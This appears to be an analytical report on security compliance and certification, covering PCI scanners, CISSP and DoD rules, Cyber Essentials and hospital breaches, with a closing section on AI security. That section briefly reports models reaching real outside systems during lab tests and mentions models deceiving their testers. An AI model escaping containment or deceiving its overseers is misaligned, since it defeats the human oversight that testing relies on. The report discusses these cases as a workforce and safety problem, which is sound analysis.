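Target's most expensive mistake was to misjudge the urgent alerts that its detection software sent on 30 November and again around 2 December, when the stolen data began to leave the network. Security staff did not act on them, and they had not allowed the software to delete the malware automatically. Mulligan told the senators that staff had seen and evaluated some of the intruders' activity. He added that Target logged more than a billion events a day, which its software cut to a few hundred for people to review.

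An auditor can confirm that such software is running and that someone is on shift to read the alerts. Picking out the right alert from a few hundred takes safety depth, and a certificate is little evidence that the person on shift has it.

### A shop with 35 planted flaws

Both companies had an on-site assessor. Most shops have only the scan and the questionnaire, so Rahaman and colleagues tested how reliable a passed scan is. They built a working online shop and planted 35 flaws in it. A scanner could in principle detect 29 of them from outside. The other six involved stored data, such as passwords kept in plain text, which no outside scan can detect. The council's rules required shops to fix 26 of the 29 detectable flaws.

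The researchers then ordered scans as any customer would. After each scan, they made only the repairs that the scanning company required and ordered another, until the shop passed. Then they counted the remaining flaws. They withheld the companies' names because some contracts forbid customers to publish test results.

| Scanner | Price | On the council's list | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
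|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 1 | $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 4 | $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

Scanners 1 and 4 have identical results because the cheaper company uses the more expensive company's scanning system. That leaves three independent approved scanners, which are too few to rank the market, but all three passed a shop that should have failed.

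Part of the problem was technical. All six scanners missed both planted SQL injection flaws, the type of weakness that had let intruders into Heartland more than a decade earlier, even though each scan sent between roughly 24,000 and 147,000 requests. Rahaman and colleagues accept that such flaws are hard to find from outside. They also ran four general website scanners from outside the card scheme. One found one of the two flaws, and the other three found neither.

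Leniency is harder to excuse. All six scanners detected that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database, which means automatic failure under the council's guidelines. Only scanners 2 and 5 treated it that way, while the others noted it in the report and let the shop pass. Rahaman and colleagues point to the incentive to be lenient, since a strict scanning company may lose customers who are tired of failing.

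They next wrote their own scanner, with 17 tests that would not disturb a live site, and ran it on 1,203 sites that take card payments. It found that 94% had at least one flaw and 86% had at least one that the standard requires them to fix. They assume that most of these sites had passed an official scan, since a bank would otherwise have had reason to act. But they could not check this, and some banks may not be reading the reports.

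The 86% also depends heavily on a single test. On 63% of the sites, pages loaded scripts from other sources without checking them for tampering. This is a real weakness, but to exploit it an attacker would first have to get a malicious script into one of those sources. Rahaman and colleagues do not give the result without this test, but their other figures give a range. They found 1,031 sites that needed a compulsory repair, and 520 of those needed two or more, so all 520 would still fail without the script test. At most 520 of the 760 sites that failed the script test can be in that group, so at least 240 needed no other compulsory repair. Without the script test, then, between 520 and 791 sites, or 43% to 66%, would fail. That is still a poor result for sites whose owners had supposedly been showing their banks a clean scan every three months.

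The council passed the paper to the companies that run the test sites used to qualify scanners for its list, and said it keeps changing those tests so that scanning companies cannot learn them. It also said it warns or removes scanning companies when their customers complain. Complaints are more likely to expose a scanner that raises false alarms than a lenient one, since a shop that has just passed has little reason to complain.

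### Following the standard to the letter

Stevens and colleagues asked what security problems would remain if a company did everything a standard required and nothing more. They examined three American standards: PCI DSS version 3.2, the Internal Revenue Service's rules for protecting tax records, and one of the security standards for the electric grid. All four compliance experts who worked with the team had seen auditors use these documents as bare checklists, although nobody meant them to be used that way.

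At least three researchers read each standard line by line and separately logged anything that could leave a compliant organisation insecure. They dropped any problem they could not all agree on. They then rated how likely each remaining problem was to occur and how much damage it would do, and combined the two ratings into a risk level.

| Standard | Controls | Issues | Extremely high | High | Moderate | Low |
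|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax records | 309 | 81 | 2 | 13 | 32 | 34 |
| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 0 | 8 | 22 | 16 |
| Electric grid | 79 | 21 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The card standard had the fewest issues per control. Most of its 46 issues were instructions too vague to be safe. For example, it required companies to hire testers to attack their systems and then to fix what the testers found, but it set no deadline and assigned the work to no one. A company could also pass with no security at all outside the part of the network that held card data, which is directly relevant to the Heartland breach and perhaps to Target's. Two clauses added checks for companies that had installed certain optional monitoring tools, so a company could avoid the checks by not installing them.

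The team asked experts to judge 49 of the 148 issues, chosen to include most of the serious ones. The experts confirmed 36, called 10 plausible and rejected 3. For payment cards, an expert from an organisation belonging to the council reviewed 20 issues, confirmed 18 from experience and called the other two plausible. The grid expert, who had helped write the grid standards, confirmed only one of nine and called seven plausible, partly because other documents in the same family fill some of the gaps. These judgments are thin support, since each standard had only one expert, except the tax rules, which had two. "Confirmed" means that the expert had seen the problem in practice, which doesn't show that an attacker had used it to get in.

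The researchers had difficulty reporting their results. None of the three standards was open for comment at the time, and there was no set way to report a dangerous instruction in one. The researchers contacted the tax service nine times in three months and received only automatic replies. The organizations that maintain public lists of software flaws said flaws in compliance documents were outside their remit. Some officials at the Department of Homeland Security wanted to help, but its external affairs office told them to stop.

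The card council was the most responsive. Through its member organisation, the team got its findings to the group drafting version 4, and heard back that the draft already extended the rules to the whole network. The grid expert also promised to raise the findings, but expected the next revision to take years, which would leave attackers time to exploit any gaps in the current standard.

### "Not compliant when breached"

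The card industry's usual answer to cases like Heartland is that the standard works, and that companies are breached because they let their compliance lapse after the assessor leaves. *Visa security summit opens with no sympathy for Heartland* reports a speech in which Visa acknowledged that Heartland had validated its compliance and blamed the breach on a "lack of ongoing vigilance in maintaining compliance".

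Rich Mogull, founder of the security consultancy Securosis, mocked this argument at the time. He told SC Magazine that no compliant company ever seems to get breached, since so many turn out afterwards not to have been compliant. No breach could disprove the argument he was mocking, and the same is true of Ron Ross's defence of NIST's guidance.

A version of Visa's claim can be tested, because companies certainly do lapse between assessments. The assessor who spoke to Stevens and colleagues said companies often put off repairs, then assign one or two people full-time for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection to finish just in time. This is weak evidence of crowding out, because 80 working days at most is little time for a big retailer, and some of it goes into closing real security holes. It is much better evidence of lapses, since those holes had been open for months. Even so, evidence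 from Cyber Essentials, a British scheme, suggests that basic controls can reduce harm when organisations keep them running.

Heartland is still a poor example of a company lapsing after certification. The web form's flaw was years old, and by Carr's account the intruders were already in the corporate network when the assessor certified the company in April 2008. Heartland maintained that it changed nothing significant between then and May. It had a motive to say so, but the age of the flaw does not depend on its word. Either the flaw broke the rules and assessors had been passing a non-compliant company for years, or the rules did not cover it and a compliant company could be robbed this way. Visa may have found other violations that did begin after April, but its speech named none.

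Neither Target's account nor the card networks' settles whether Target was compliant when it was breached. Target wrote in its *Form 10-Q* (2014), a quarterly report to investors, that an independent assessor had found its payment network compliant in autumn 2013, but that an investigator working for the card networks claimed it was not compliant at the time of the breach. Target believed it would owe the networks compensation only if a court found that it had been non-compliant and that this had contributed to the breach. The networks therefore stood to gain from their investigator's finding, and Target from its assessor's.

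Even if investigators are right that every breached company had violated the standard, this helps to explain breaches only if violations were less common elsewhere. Rahaman and colleagues found that 86% of ordinary shops had a flaw the standard required them to fix, so violations would be at most about 1.16 times (1/0.86) as common at breached companies. Without the script test, the share of ordinary shops could be as low as 43% and the ratio as high as 2.3, a difference that would be worth knowing about. But those figures come from 17 light tests of public websites. Forensic investigators with access to a whole network would find more violations almost anywhere, which would bring the ratio back toward 1.

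Even if Visa is right about lapses, a certificate only shows that a company complied in the weeks around its assessment, and a bank or customer who relies on it in month eleven is mostly guessing. To test Visa's claim properly, the card brands could publish, for each breach, which requirement the company had failed, when the failure began and whether it let the thieves in. They could also have the same investigators examine a few similar companies that had not been breached, without telling them which companies had lost data.

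## How cybersecurity came to certify its people

Target's certificate covered its payment network and contained little information about the staff who ran it. Cybersecurity has separate certificates for people, and practitioners disagree about those too.

### From 50 holders to 191,000

In 1989 several groups of security practitioners formed the body now called ISC2. ISC2 (2024) dates its first "common body of knowledge", an outline of what a practitioner should know, to 1992. In 1994 it launched an exam based on that outline, the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP). Nearly 50 people earned the title in the first year, and by December 2025, 191,036 people held it.

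The exam for the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP) certificate is a three-hour multiple-choice test of 100 to 150 questions in eight subject areas, from risk management to software. Candidates also need five years of security work, though a degree can replace one of them, and an endorsement from someone who already holds an ISC2 certificate. In *ISC2 Certified Information Systems Security Professional*, the American National Standards Institute, which accredits exam bodies, describes the CISSP as a mid-level certificate that is not meant as a first step into the profession.

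ISC2 revises the exam every three years after a job task analysis among its members. The 2024 revision changed how the subject areas are weighted but kept the areas, whose names have barely changed since 2015. The field may have a stable core, or the exam may have fallen behind. The names alone do not show which is true, because a heading like "security operations" can cover almost anything.

Organisations with different backgrounds introduced rival exams. ISACA, which began in 1969 as an association of computer auditors, offers a certificate for auditors, the CISA. In 2002 it added one for security managers, the CISM, which more than 100,000 people have earned, according to ISACA's *CISM has been earned by more than 100,000 information security professionals*. The SANS Institute and CompTIA, an IT industry association, also sell security exams.

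Candidates or their employers pay for certification. The CISSP exam costs $749, and holders owe $135 a year. Those yearly fees would bring ISC2 about $26 million a year if every holder paid. An exam body therefore earns more when employers ask for its certificate, whether or not certified staff prevent more breaches.

### A condition of work

The US Defense Department made certificates compulsory. It issued Directive 8570 in 2004 and set out the details in a manual, *Information Assurance Workforce Improvement Program* (2005). The rules applied, regardless of job title, to anyone with privileged access, meaning the power to change a system's settings, accounts or security. The manual gives mechanics and infantry as examples of people who could be covered.

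New technical staff had six months to earn a certificate, and new civilian employees had to accept this as a "condition of employment". Existing staff had up to four years, while contractors needed a certificate before they started. Anyone who missed the deadline lost privileged access unless a senior official granted a waiver, which normally lasted no more than six months.

The manual listed 13 certificates from five organisations and matched them to technical and managerial posts at three levels. The CISSP was one option among several, although *Approaches to Professionalization*, a chapter in a 2013 report by the National Research Council, an advisory body to the US government, states that the directive required it. For the most senior technical posts, the department also accepted the CISA, so someone could meet the main requirement for defending a large network with an auditing qualification.

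Besides an exam, the rules required technical staff to get a certificate in the operating system they ran and pass a practical evaluation on the job. But managers had to review certification status and renewal rates, the department used its workforce figures in its yearly FISMA reports, and a certificate is much easier to count than a good practical evaluation.

In 2023 DoD replaced the manual with its *Cyberspace Workforce Qualification and Management Program*, part of the 8140 policy series. Staff now have nine months to show knowledge, through a certificate, a degree or approved training, and 12 months to show on the job that they can do the work. DoD components may test them in simulated environments. A certificate gets onto the approved list only if an independent reviewer confirms that its content matches at least 70% of a role's core tasks, knowledge and skills. Contractors still have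 to show only knowledge, unless their contract requires more.

This is a better design, but the department has been slower to measure ability than knowledge. Isnor (2026) counts 61 accepted certificates and 214 government courses in *DOD 8140 Deep Dive*, a briefing from the department's cyber workforce office. The armed services first reported their cybersecurity staff's knowledge qualifications in February 2025. Reports on ability followed a year later, but only as a yes or no, and the department had not yet decided what it would measure in 2027.

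### The certificate as a filter

Civilian employers are free to ignore certificates. *Programs.com Releases New Study on Cybersecurity Certification Requirements in 2026* (2026), a careers website's review of 2,694 job listings, found that most did not require one. Yet in ISC2's *2026 Value of Cybersecurity Certifications Report* (2026), 44% of respondents gave qualifying for a job as a reason for taking their first certificate, and 45% cited gaining basic knowledge or skills. Both organisations have a commercial interest in the subject. The findings are compatible, since an employer can prefer certified applicants without requiring a certificate.

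The National Research Council heard at its workshops that the case for screening job applicants by certificate is strongest at small organisations, where nobody may know enough about security to question an applicant. It also heard that many highly qualified people held no certificate. A few participants said they sometimes left their certificates off their CVs because some employers thought less of people who listed them.

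Suppose 200 people apply for a job and 20 of them are excellent. Twelve of the excellent applicants and 60 of the others hold the certificate. An employer who interviews ten applicants at random would meet one excellent applicant on average. Choosing the ten at random from the 72 certificate holders raises that average to about 1.7, so a manager who cannot judge technical skill would be right to use the filter. But the filter also excludes eight of the 20 excellent applicants. If those eight mostly taught themselves by breaking into systems, the employer ends up with a team that lacks their way of thinking.

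Employers can also read too much into the certificate. In *Next In Cybersecurity Certifications*, Hoover (2010) quoted Hord Tipton, then executive director of ISC2, as complaining that people took the CISSP to mean expertise in everything, although "we don't sell it that way".

### "A dangerously false sense of security"

The best-known attack on the certificates came in 2010 from a commission of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Karen Evans, a former federal chief information officer, and Franklin Reeder wrote the commission's report. CSIS's summary, *A Human Capital Crisis in Cybersecurity*, quotes an estimate that the United States had about 1,000 people with the necessary specialised skills but needed 10,000 to 30,000.

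The commission agreed that existing certification was "not merely inadequate" and created "a dangerously false sense of security". It held that people were spending scarce money on credentials that did not demonstrably make them better at dealing with risk. It also said the credentials tested skill in documenting compliance rather than in preventing and stopping attacks. It wanted technically rigorous certificates with a demanding, supervised practical component.

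The commission's charge about compliance is hard to reconcile with the CISSP's syllabus. The exam then covered ten areas, including cryptography and network security, and only one had compliance in its title. The commission's argument for practical tests was stronger, because someone can answer multiple-choice questions about cryptography without being able to find a flaw in a working system.

ISC2 responded with a survey of 700 security professionals. Kubota, an editor at Federal News Radio, reported that 69% did not believe a government-run board of examiners would close the gap between certificates and the skills employers needed. Tipton said licensing was "trying to solve the wrong problem". ISC2 had an interest in protecting its own exam, and respondents' doubts about a government board do not show that the existing exams worked.

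Another critic, the security researcher Michal Zalewski, found it bizarre that the commission's report was so critical of certificates and then proposed a federal certification programme (Zalewski, 2010, *Commission on Cybersecurity for the 44th Presidency and your right to cyber*). Dan Geer, who sat on the commission, replied on the same mailing list that certification was coming and that he did not like it either (Geer, 2010, *Re*). He argued that demand for expertise exceeded supply, so the proportion of charlatans was rising.

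TaoSecurity's blog post *"Untrained" or Uncertified IT Workers Are Not the Primary Security Problem* (2010) raised a more basic objection, calling it a myth that a better-trained and more professional IT workforce would improve security. That goes too far as a general rule, but it fits the OPM breach, where better exam results would not have made the agency's leaders act on the inspectors' warnings.

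### When an occupation is ready

*Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (2013), a National Research Council report commissioned by the Department of Homeland Security, concluded that the field was too young and changing too fast to risk the rigidity that usually comes with professional status. It also found the field too varied to treat as one profession. Help desk staff and secure network designers both do security work, but they need to know different things.

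The National Research Council did not rule out professionalising particular occupations. The final chapter of its report, *Conclusions, Recommendation, and Criteria for Professionalization of Cybersecurity*, sets two conditions for doing so.

1. The occupation has well-defined characteristics. These are a stable body of knowledge against which people can be judged, stable roles and boundaries with other occupations, clear career ladders, and agreed ethical standards. An occupation need not have all of them, but the more it has, the readier it is.

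2. There is credible evidence of deficiencies in the workforce, such as missing skills, doubts about practitioners' legitimacy or a lack of accountability. Anyone proposing an exam or licence should identify each deficiency separately and make a compelling case that the measure would remedy it, at a cost lower than the benefit.

The council identified specific drawbacks. Exams and degrees take time and money, which keeps some people out, although a recognised profession may attract recruits. New requirements can drive out people who moved into security from other IT jobs. Employers who rely too heavily on certificates may reject self-taught hackers, who are some of the field's most effective workers. Agreeing on an exam's content takes time, so the content may be out of date when the exam appears. People who pass may also stop learning. For these reasons, the council suggested encouraging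 some measures before requiring them.

It found a widely accepted case for professionalising immediately in only one area, the examination of digital evidence for use in court. Law and established procedure define that work narrowly, and certification with regular retesting suits it. Even there, two federal organisations disagreed about certification. One wanted all its examiners certified to make them more credible as witnesses. The other discouraged certification because it feared that a capable examiner might fail an exam and be questioned about it in court.

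The council thought it was too early for the government to require a licence to practise in most of the field. A licensed civil engineer can say with some certainty that a bridge will stand under given conditions, but nobody can predict with similar certainty whether software will withstand an attack. Ernest McDuffie, who led the federal programme for cybersecurity education, agreed in Nextgov's *Feds Already Knew It's Too Soon for Cyber Workforce Standards*.

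Reeder defended the 2010 report in FedTech's *The Case for Professionalizing Cybersecurity* (2014). The council's conclusion surprised and dismayed him, and he thought people could have said much the same about medicine in the early twentieth century. He called it "a dangerous notion" to wait for the field to stabilise when reports of weaknesses arrived almost daily.

He was right that a fast-changing field can still need standards, but the council had allowed for this. It asked for stable but "not necessarily static" knowledge, and accepted that even a rapidly evolving profession can have a lasting core. Medicine is also an awkward example for him. The council pointed out that doctors were still debating how to train their successors a century after the reforms he had in mind, and that medicine had made certification easier by dividing into specialities. It wondered whether cybersecurity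 would last a century in anything like its present form.

The two sides were closer than Reeder's tone suggests. Three of his five recommendations to organisations concerned basic controls, secure design and automated tools. The other two were to support more rigorous credentials and, where risks were higher, to insist on successful practical experience in the role a person would fill. His example of a good credential was one for operators of the smart electric grid, the kind of specific occupation the council wanted to consider case by case.

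### Breaking in to pass

Practical exams existed alongside the CISSP throughout this dispute. The best known is the Offensive Security Certified Professional, or OSCP. Candidates have just under 24 hours to break into several machines on a private network, and another 24 to write a report on how they did it. Candidates who can name attacks but cannot carry them out will fail.

This kind of exam is much closer to a test of safety depth, though it has limits. Candidates attack machines built for the exam, so they are looking for flaws the examiner already knows about. An exam that used only published flaws would not test the skill of finding new ones, which the State Department's testers sometimes needed. An examiner could plant new flaws in purpose-built software, but would have to keep replacing them as candidates shared the answers. Another limit is that the OSCP tests only attacking, while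 the work also includes defending, which may require persuading a manager to switch off a profitable system.

The Defense Department is still working out how to use practical tests. Isnor reports that the department has set up an expert group to decide how to judge eight providers' "ranges", which are simulated networks where staff practise attack and defence.

The UK Cyber Security Council, which received a royal charter in 2022, awards titles up to "chartered" in particular specialisms, and assessors judge applicants partly on evidence of their past work. Dividing the titles by specialism fits the American council's advice against a single set of requirements for several occupations. Salve Regina University's *Professionalizing Cybersecurity* proposes a national association for the United States, modelled on those for doctors and lawyers, that would set standards and prescribe training.

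### Do certified staff prevent breaches?

There is no sound evidence on whether certifying security staff reduces breaches. The closest study, *Examining the Level of Education Factors on Reducing Data Security Breaches* (2018), compared security managers' certificates, education, training and experience with the number of breaches at their organisations. It is correlational, so it cannot show whether certificates made any difference.

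It is hard to tell whether certified staff affect the risk of a breach or breaches lead companies to hire certified staff. *Cybersecurity Hiring in Response to Data Breaches* (2021) found that companies advertise for significantly more security staff in the quarters after a breach. A company may therefore have many certified staff because it was breached, which would make certificates look harmful. Certificates could also look more effective than they are if careful companies are more likely to hire certified people.

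In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues used a national survey of Israeli firms to study the 993 that knew of security guidance the government had issued in 2017. Firms with more security precautions at first appeared more likely to have had an incident. The researchers then used firms' answers about whether they had fully implemented the guidance to estimate the effect of precautions adopted before the incidents, and found that more precautions meant fewer incidents. They counted technical and organisational precautions but did not test the effect of certified staff.

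*The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches*, which covers breaches from 2005 to 2017, found that companies whose chief executives had IT expertise reported fewer breaches. But expertise is not the same as a certificate, and companies that choose such chief executives may differ from others in many ways.

Directive 8570 made better evidence possible. Existing staff had up to four years to comply, so some units probably reached full certification well before others. The department could have compared incidents before and after compliance in units that complied early and units that complied late. It could still do this under the 8140 rules if it analyses the results and, ideally, publishes them.

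There is little sign that the time spent on certificates crowds out other work. According to the 2005 manual, ISC2 required 120 hours of continuing education every three years. That averages 40 hours a year, or about 2% of a 2,000-hour working year, and some of that education is presumably useful. The larger risk is in hiring, because applicants whom an employer rejects for lacking a certificate do no security work there.

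### AI security against the council's criteria

AI security in 2026 only partly meets the council's first condition. Much of the work of guarding model weights, logging access and isolating test machines relies on established security knowledge that an examiner could test now. Knowledge about deceptive or reckless models is far less settled, and experts do not reliably agree on what good safety research looks like.

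The boundaries of the occupation are no clearer. Isnor's briefing lists no AI security role. It puts "AI Test & Evaluation Specialist" and "AI Risk & Ethics Specialist" in a data and AI group, while security architects and incident responders belong to a cybersecurity group under a different office. Someone who tests whether a model deceives its users would therefore need different qualifications from someone who keeps that model off the internet. The department has set February 2028 as the date for knowledge qualifications in the AI roles.

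Career paths in AI security are appearing, but mostly from cybersecurity organizations. ISC2 has an AI exam, and ISACA announced an AI security certificate open only to people who already hold its CISM or the CISSP. To earn ISACA's certificate, a machine learning researcher who has spent five years studying deceptive behavior in models would first have to qualify as a security manager or a general security professional. The council warned about this barrier to entry, which affects people the field needs.

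The council worried that a narrow code of ethics might forbid legitimate attacks on computer systems. A similar code could obstruct AI researchers who train a model to misbehave so that they can study it.

There is better evidence for the council's second condition, a deficiency in the workforce. Models reached real outside systems during tests at Anthropic, and AISI tightened its own internet controls after an incident. Even leading organisations evidently need more skill in containing capable models. A practical exam could test part of that skill by asking candidates to find and close every hidden way out of a supposedly sealed environment. It is not yet known whether people who passed would run safer tests, and the exam bodies should have to find out before employers require the certificate.

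The shortage of people who can tell whether a model is deceiving its testers is at least as serious, but an exam is a poor remedy. Examiners would need to know the right answers, and researchers do not yet have them for many of the hardest questions.

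## Cyber Essentials and US hospitals: when basic controls reduce harm

The payment card standard has hundreds of controls, and companies that passed it still lost data through ordinary weaknesses. Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme launched in 2014, asks for much less. It grew out of investigations by CESG, a forerunner of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), into attacks on several large organisations. Anne W, the NCSC's head of industry assurance, writes in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* that the attackers were capable but their techniques were not cutting-edge. CESG concluded that one or more of five controls would have stopped the attacks.

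### Five controls and two certificates

Cyber Essentials requires an organisation to put firewalls between its network and the internet, set up its devices securely, limit each user's access to what the job needs, block malware, and install security updates. For the basic certificate, the organisation fills in an online self-assessment questionnaire, gets sign-off from its board, and sends supporting documents for review. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of its systems against the same five controls. Organisations have to renew every year.

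The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) runs the scheme with the NCSC. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) reports that 31,294 organisations gained the basic certificate in the year to February 2024, and 9,905 of them also held Plus. Those 31,294 are fewer than 1% of eligible organisations, as The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* pointed out.

Applicants pay for their own assessment, which one of more than 340 certification bodies usually carries out. DSIT's evaluators interviewed 33 users, and ten said their certification body also gave them regular advice. This is useful to a small firm with no security staff, but it means some assessors are partly checking their own advice.

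### What the controls would stop

*Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019), a government-funded study, tested the five controls on paper. The team randomly sampled 200 of the 10,488 software and hardware vulnerabilities listed in a public database over two years. They also studied four small and medium-sized firms: a finance company, a specialist scientific group, a web developer and a hotel business. From interviews and reviews of each firm's network, they worked out which vulnerabilities applied to it. Two researchers then judged independently whether the controls would stop an attacker from exploiting each vulnerability over the internet with widely available tools.

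Of the 200 vulnerabilities, 137 applied to at least one firm. The controls would fully stop 95 of these (69%), partly stop 40 (29%) and do nothing about two, which came from flaws that nobody could fix. At each firm, the controls would fully stop between 62% and 72% of the vulnerabilities that applied. Installing updates helped most often.

DSIT's evaluation cites an earlier report on this research for the claim that the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities. That figure appears to count both full and partial mitigations, which together make up 135 of the 137 vulnerabilities, or 98.5%. But 38 of the 40 partial cases depended on a supplier releasing a patch, and a fully compliant firm could still be open to attack until then.

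The study also assumed that firms followed the guidelines almost perfectly. Real companies often don't. The card assessor, for example, described repairs put off until just before an inspection. The database also favoured the controls, because it lists only flaws already found and reported, which are the ones suppliers can patch. This bias matters less for small firms than it might seem. IASME, which runs the scheme for the NCSC, describes most attacks in *The reality of cyber risk* as automated, indiscriminate attempts to exploit common weaknesses.

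### Do certified organisations suffer less?

The government's main evidence on actual harm comes from insurance claims. NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* reported that certified small and medium-sized firms were 60% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. The next year's review put the difference at 80%, and *Annual Review 2024* put it at 92%. In her speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, Clark, then cybersecurity minister, cited the 92% figure and said "we can now prove" the scheme's benefits.

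The figures don't prove that. The 80% comes from comparing certified organisations with uncertified ones that had the same insurance policy. The 92% comes from the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. Neither DSIT nor Anne W gives the number of claims or mentions any adjustment for size or industry. Tech Monitor also complained that the NCSC cites its statistics without sources.

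Careful firms may be the ones that certify, and this alone could produce a large gap in claims. Suppose the certificate has no effect, every certified firm is careful, and a careful firm has a 1% chance of making a claim in a year. If one in five uncertified firms is just as careful and the rest have a 6% chance, uncertified firms average 5%, so certified firms claim 80% less often. To produce a 92% gap, the careless firms would need a claim rate of about 15%. That is a very large difference to attribute to carefulness, so this kind of selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

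The policy may explain some of the rest. Certified UK organisations with a turnover below £20 million can get it at no extra cost. It pays out up to £25,000 and, according to IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance*, excludes money stolen by cyber fraud. Some certified firms told DSIT's evaluators that they already had higher cover elsewhere, and they might well claim on that instead. An uncertified firm with the same policy presumably chose to buy it and is more likely to use it. Certified firms also went from 40% of the comparison group's claim rate to 8% in two years while the controls stayed basically the same, so something else must have been changing too.

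DSIT's evaluators surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate, but did not try to count attacks. Of the holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, but organisations without a certificate were about as confident in their own security. Holders also rated how far they would have adopted each control without the scheme, and the average scores ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. Taken at face value, these scores mean that certification changed little and the insurance gap is mostly due to selection, but the evaluators suspected that respondents overstated what they would have done without the scheme.

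Thirty-five percent of holders first got certified mainly because a government contract required it. An insurer could use these firms for a better test, comparing their claims before and after certification with those of similar firms that faced no such requirement.

The nearest thing to such a test comes from St James's Place, a wealth management company that required more than 2,800 businesses in its network to get Cyber Essentials Plus. Tech Monitor reports IASME's claim that security incidents then fell by 80%. Since the businesses had no choice, selection is much less of a problem. But IASME has an interest in the result, and without a comparison group nobody can tell whether other changes contributed to the fall. Among the certificate holders in DSIT's survey, only 8% had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage their suppliers' risks, while 35% had noticed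 no reduction and 57% could not tell.

There is better evidence that certification leads organisations to find problems. One large business told the evaluators that the scheme had alerted it to 500 to 600 machines that were nearing the end of their supported life and that nobody would otherwise have been watching. About three quarters of certificate holders had taken precautions beyond the five controls. Checking against the short list can also reveal basics that organisations miss under a broader standard. The survey included 53 organisations that held a certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, but not for Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the five controls.

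The certificate is still not a reliable guide to a particular supplier. Serious breaches at organisations that held Cyber Essentials at the time prompted a 2023 thesis at the University of Strathclyde, *Mind the security gap*. The thesis examines every question on scope and controls and every test in Cyber Essentials Plus, and includes an interview with a former assessor. It concludes that neither level can serve as independent assurance and that both work poorly in large organisations.

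The five controls very probably reduce harm when organisations run them properly. The certificate's additional effect is unknown, and the 92% figure should not be used to estimate it.

### Hospitals that bought security tools

In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) examine the difference between having a security control and running it properly. They followed US hospitals from 2005 to 2013, starting with 3,998 and ending with 5,882, and matched them to 938 reported breaches. The number of separate incidents was lower, because they counted a breach at a hospital group against every hospital in it. US law required a baseline of security but left hospitals considerable freedom over which tools to use and how to use them.

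The researchers measured security investment by counting up to ten technologies at each hospital, such as antivirus software, encryption and fingerprint scanners. They expected these technologies to work better at "substantive" adopters, which build them into daily work, than at "symbolic" adopters, which install them largely for appearances, a practice also called decoupling.

The researchers could not observe which hospitals had adopted security practices substantively and which symbolically, so they used a statistical model to sort hospitals into two groups by how their breach risk changed over the nine years. Risk stayed roughly flat after 2006 in one group, which they labelled substantive, and climbed steeply in the other, which they labelled symbolic. They then checked these labels against seven characteristics that theory had led them to expect in symbolic adopters. Six fitted, as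 hospitals in the symbolic group tended to be smaller, older, for-profit, faith-based, slower to adopt new technology and part of smaller hospital groups. Contrary to the prediction, teaching hospitals were more likely to be in the substantive group.

In outline, the model for each group is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = (a + bS) + (c + dS)\,t$$

Here $p$ is a hospital's chance of a breach in a given year, $S$ is its average number of security technologies, and $t$ is the number of years since 2005. The coefficient $b$ is the effect of one more technology in 2005, and $d$ is how much that effect changes each year.

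Across all hospitals, more technology was associated with more breaches, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. For the substantive group, $b$ was 0.38 and $d$ was 0.02; for the symbolic group, $b$ was −0.12 and $d$ was 0.06. If $d$ applies evenly from year to year, each extra technology was associated with the following change in the odds of a breach.

| Group | 2005 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
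| Substantive | +46% | +72% |
| Symbolic | −11% | +43% |

By 2013, more security technology was associated with more breaches among both substantive adopters and other hospitals, and if anything the link was stronger among substantive adopters. The coefficients therefore do not support Angst and colleagues' conclusion that the technology prevents breaches only at substantive adopters. Nor do they support Angst's statement in *Greater IT security does not equal fewer cyberattacks for hospitals, study shows*, a summary from his university's Mendoza College of Business, that only certain types of hospital seem to benefit from having more of it.

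The evidence that the groups differ therefore depends on the trend, which was significantly upward only for symbolic adopters. But the two values of $d$ differ by 0.04, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.01, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The labels are also partly circular, since the model put hospitals in the symbolic group because their breach risk rose. That group can have included at most roughly 6% of hospitals, because its estimated breach risk in 2013 was about 38 percentage points higher than the other group's, yet only 2.1% of all hospitals had a breach that year. These hospitals may have adopted security for show, or had some other problem in common.

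It is unclear why hospitals with more technology had more breaches. The researchers suggest that hackers may target hospitals that advertise advanced security or appear to have more to protect. They also tested whether breaches were leading hospitals to buy technology, and their results barely changed. Another possibility is that hospitals with more technology detect more of their breaches. The study could count only reported breaches, and it cites an estimate that just one in ten is discovered.

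Even with these flaws, this is the closest test of decoupling in security. It covers thousands of organisations under the same law, measures breaches as its outcome, and tries to distinguish owning a tool from using it. A stronger test would observe use directly, for instance by checking whether anyone responds to the tools' alerts.

Cyber Essentials could allow a simple comparison of self-assessed and independently tested controls, because both certificates cover the same five controls but only Plus requires an assessor to test them. Suppose the insurer published claims for each level among firms of similar size and industry. Much higher claims among self-assessed firms would suggest that some had not properly implemented the controls they reported. Careful firms may also be more likely to choose Plus, so the comparison would need to be limited to firms whose customers dictated the level.

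### Which AI risks are like an unlocked door

The NCSC compares the attacks that Cyber Essentials addresses to "a thief trying your front door to see if it's unlocked". These attacks are already understood and recur in much the same form, so a fixed measure can stop them. A checklist written in advance is much weaker against threats that nobody has yet described or that change in response to the defence.

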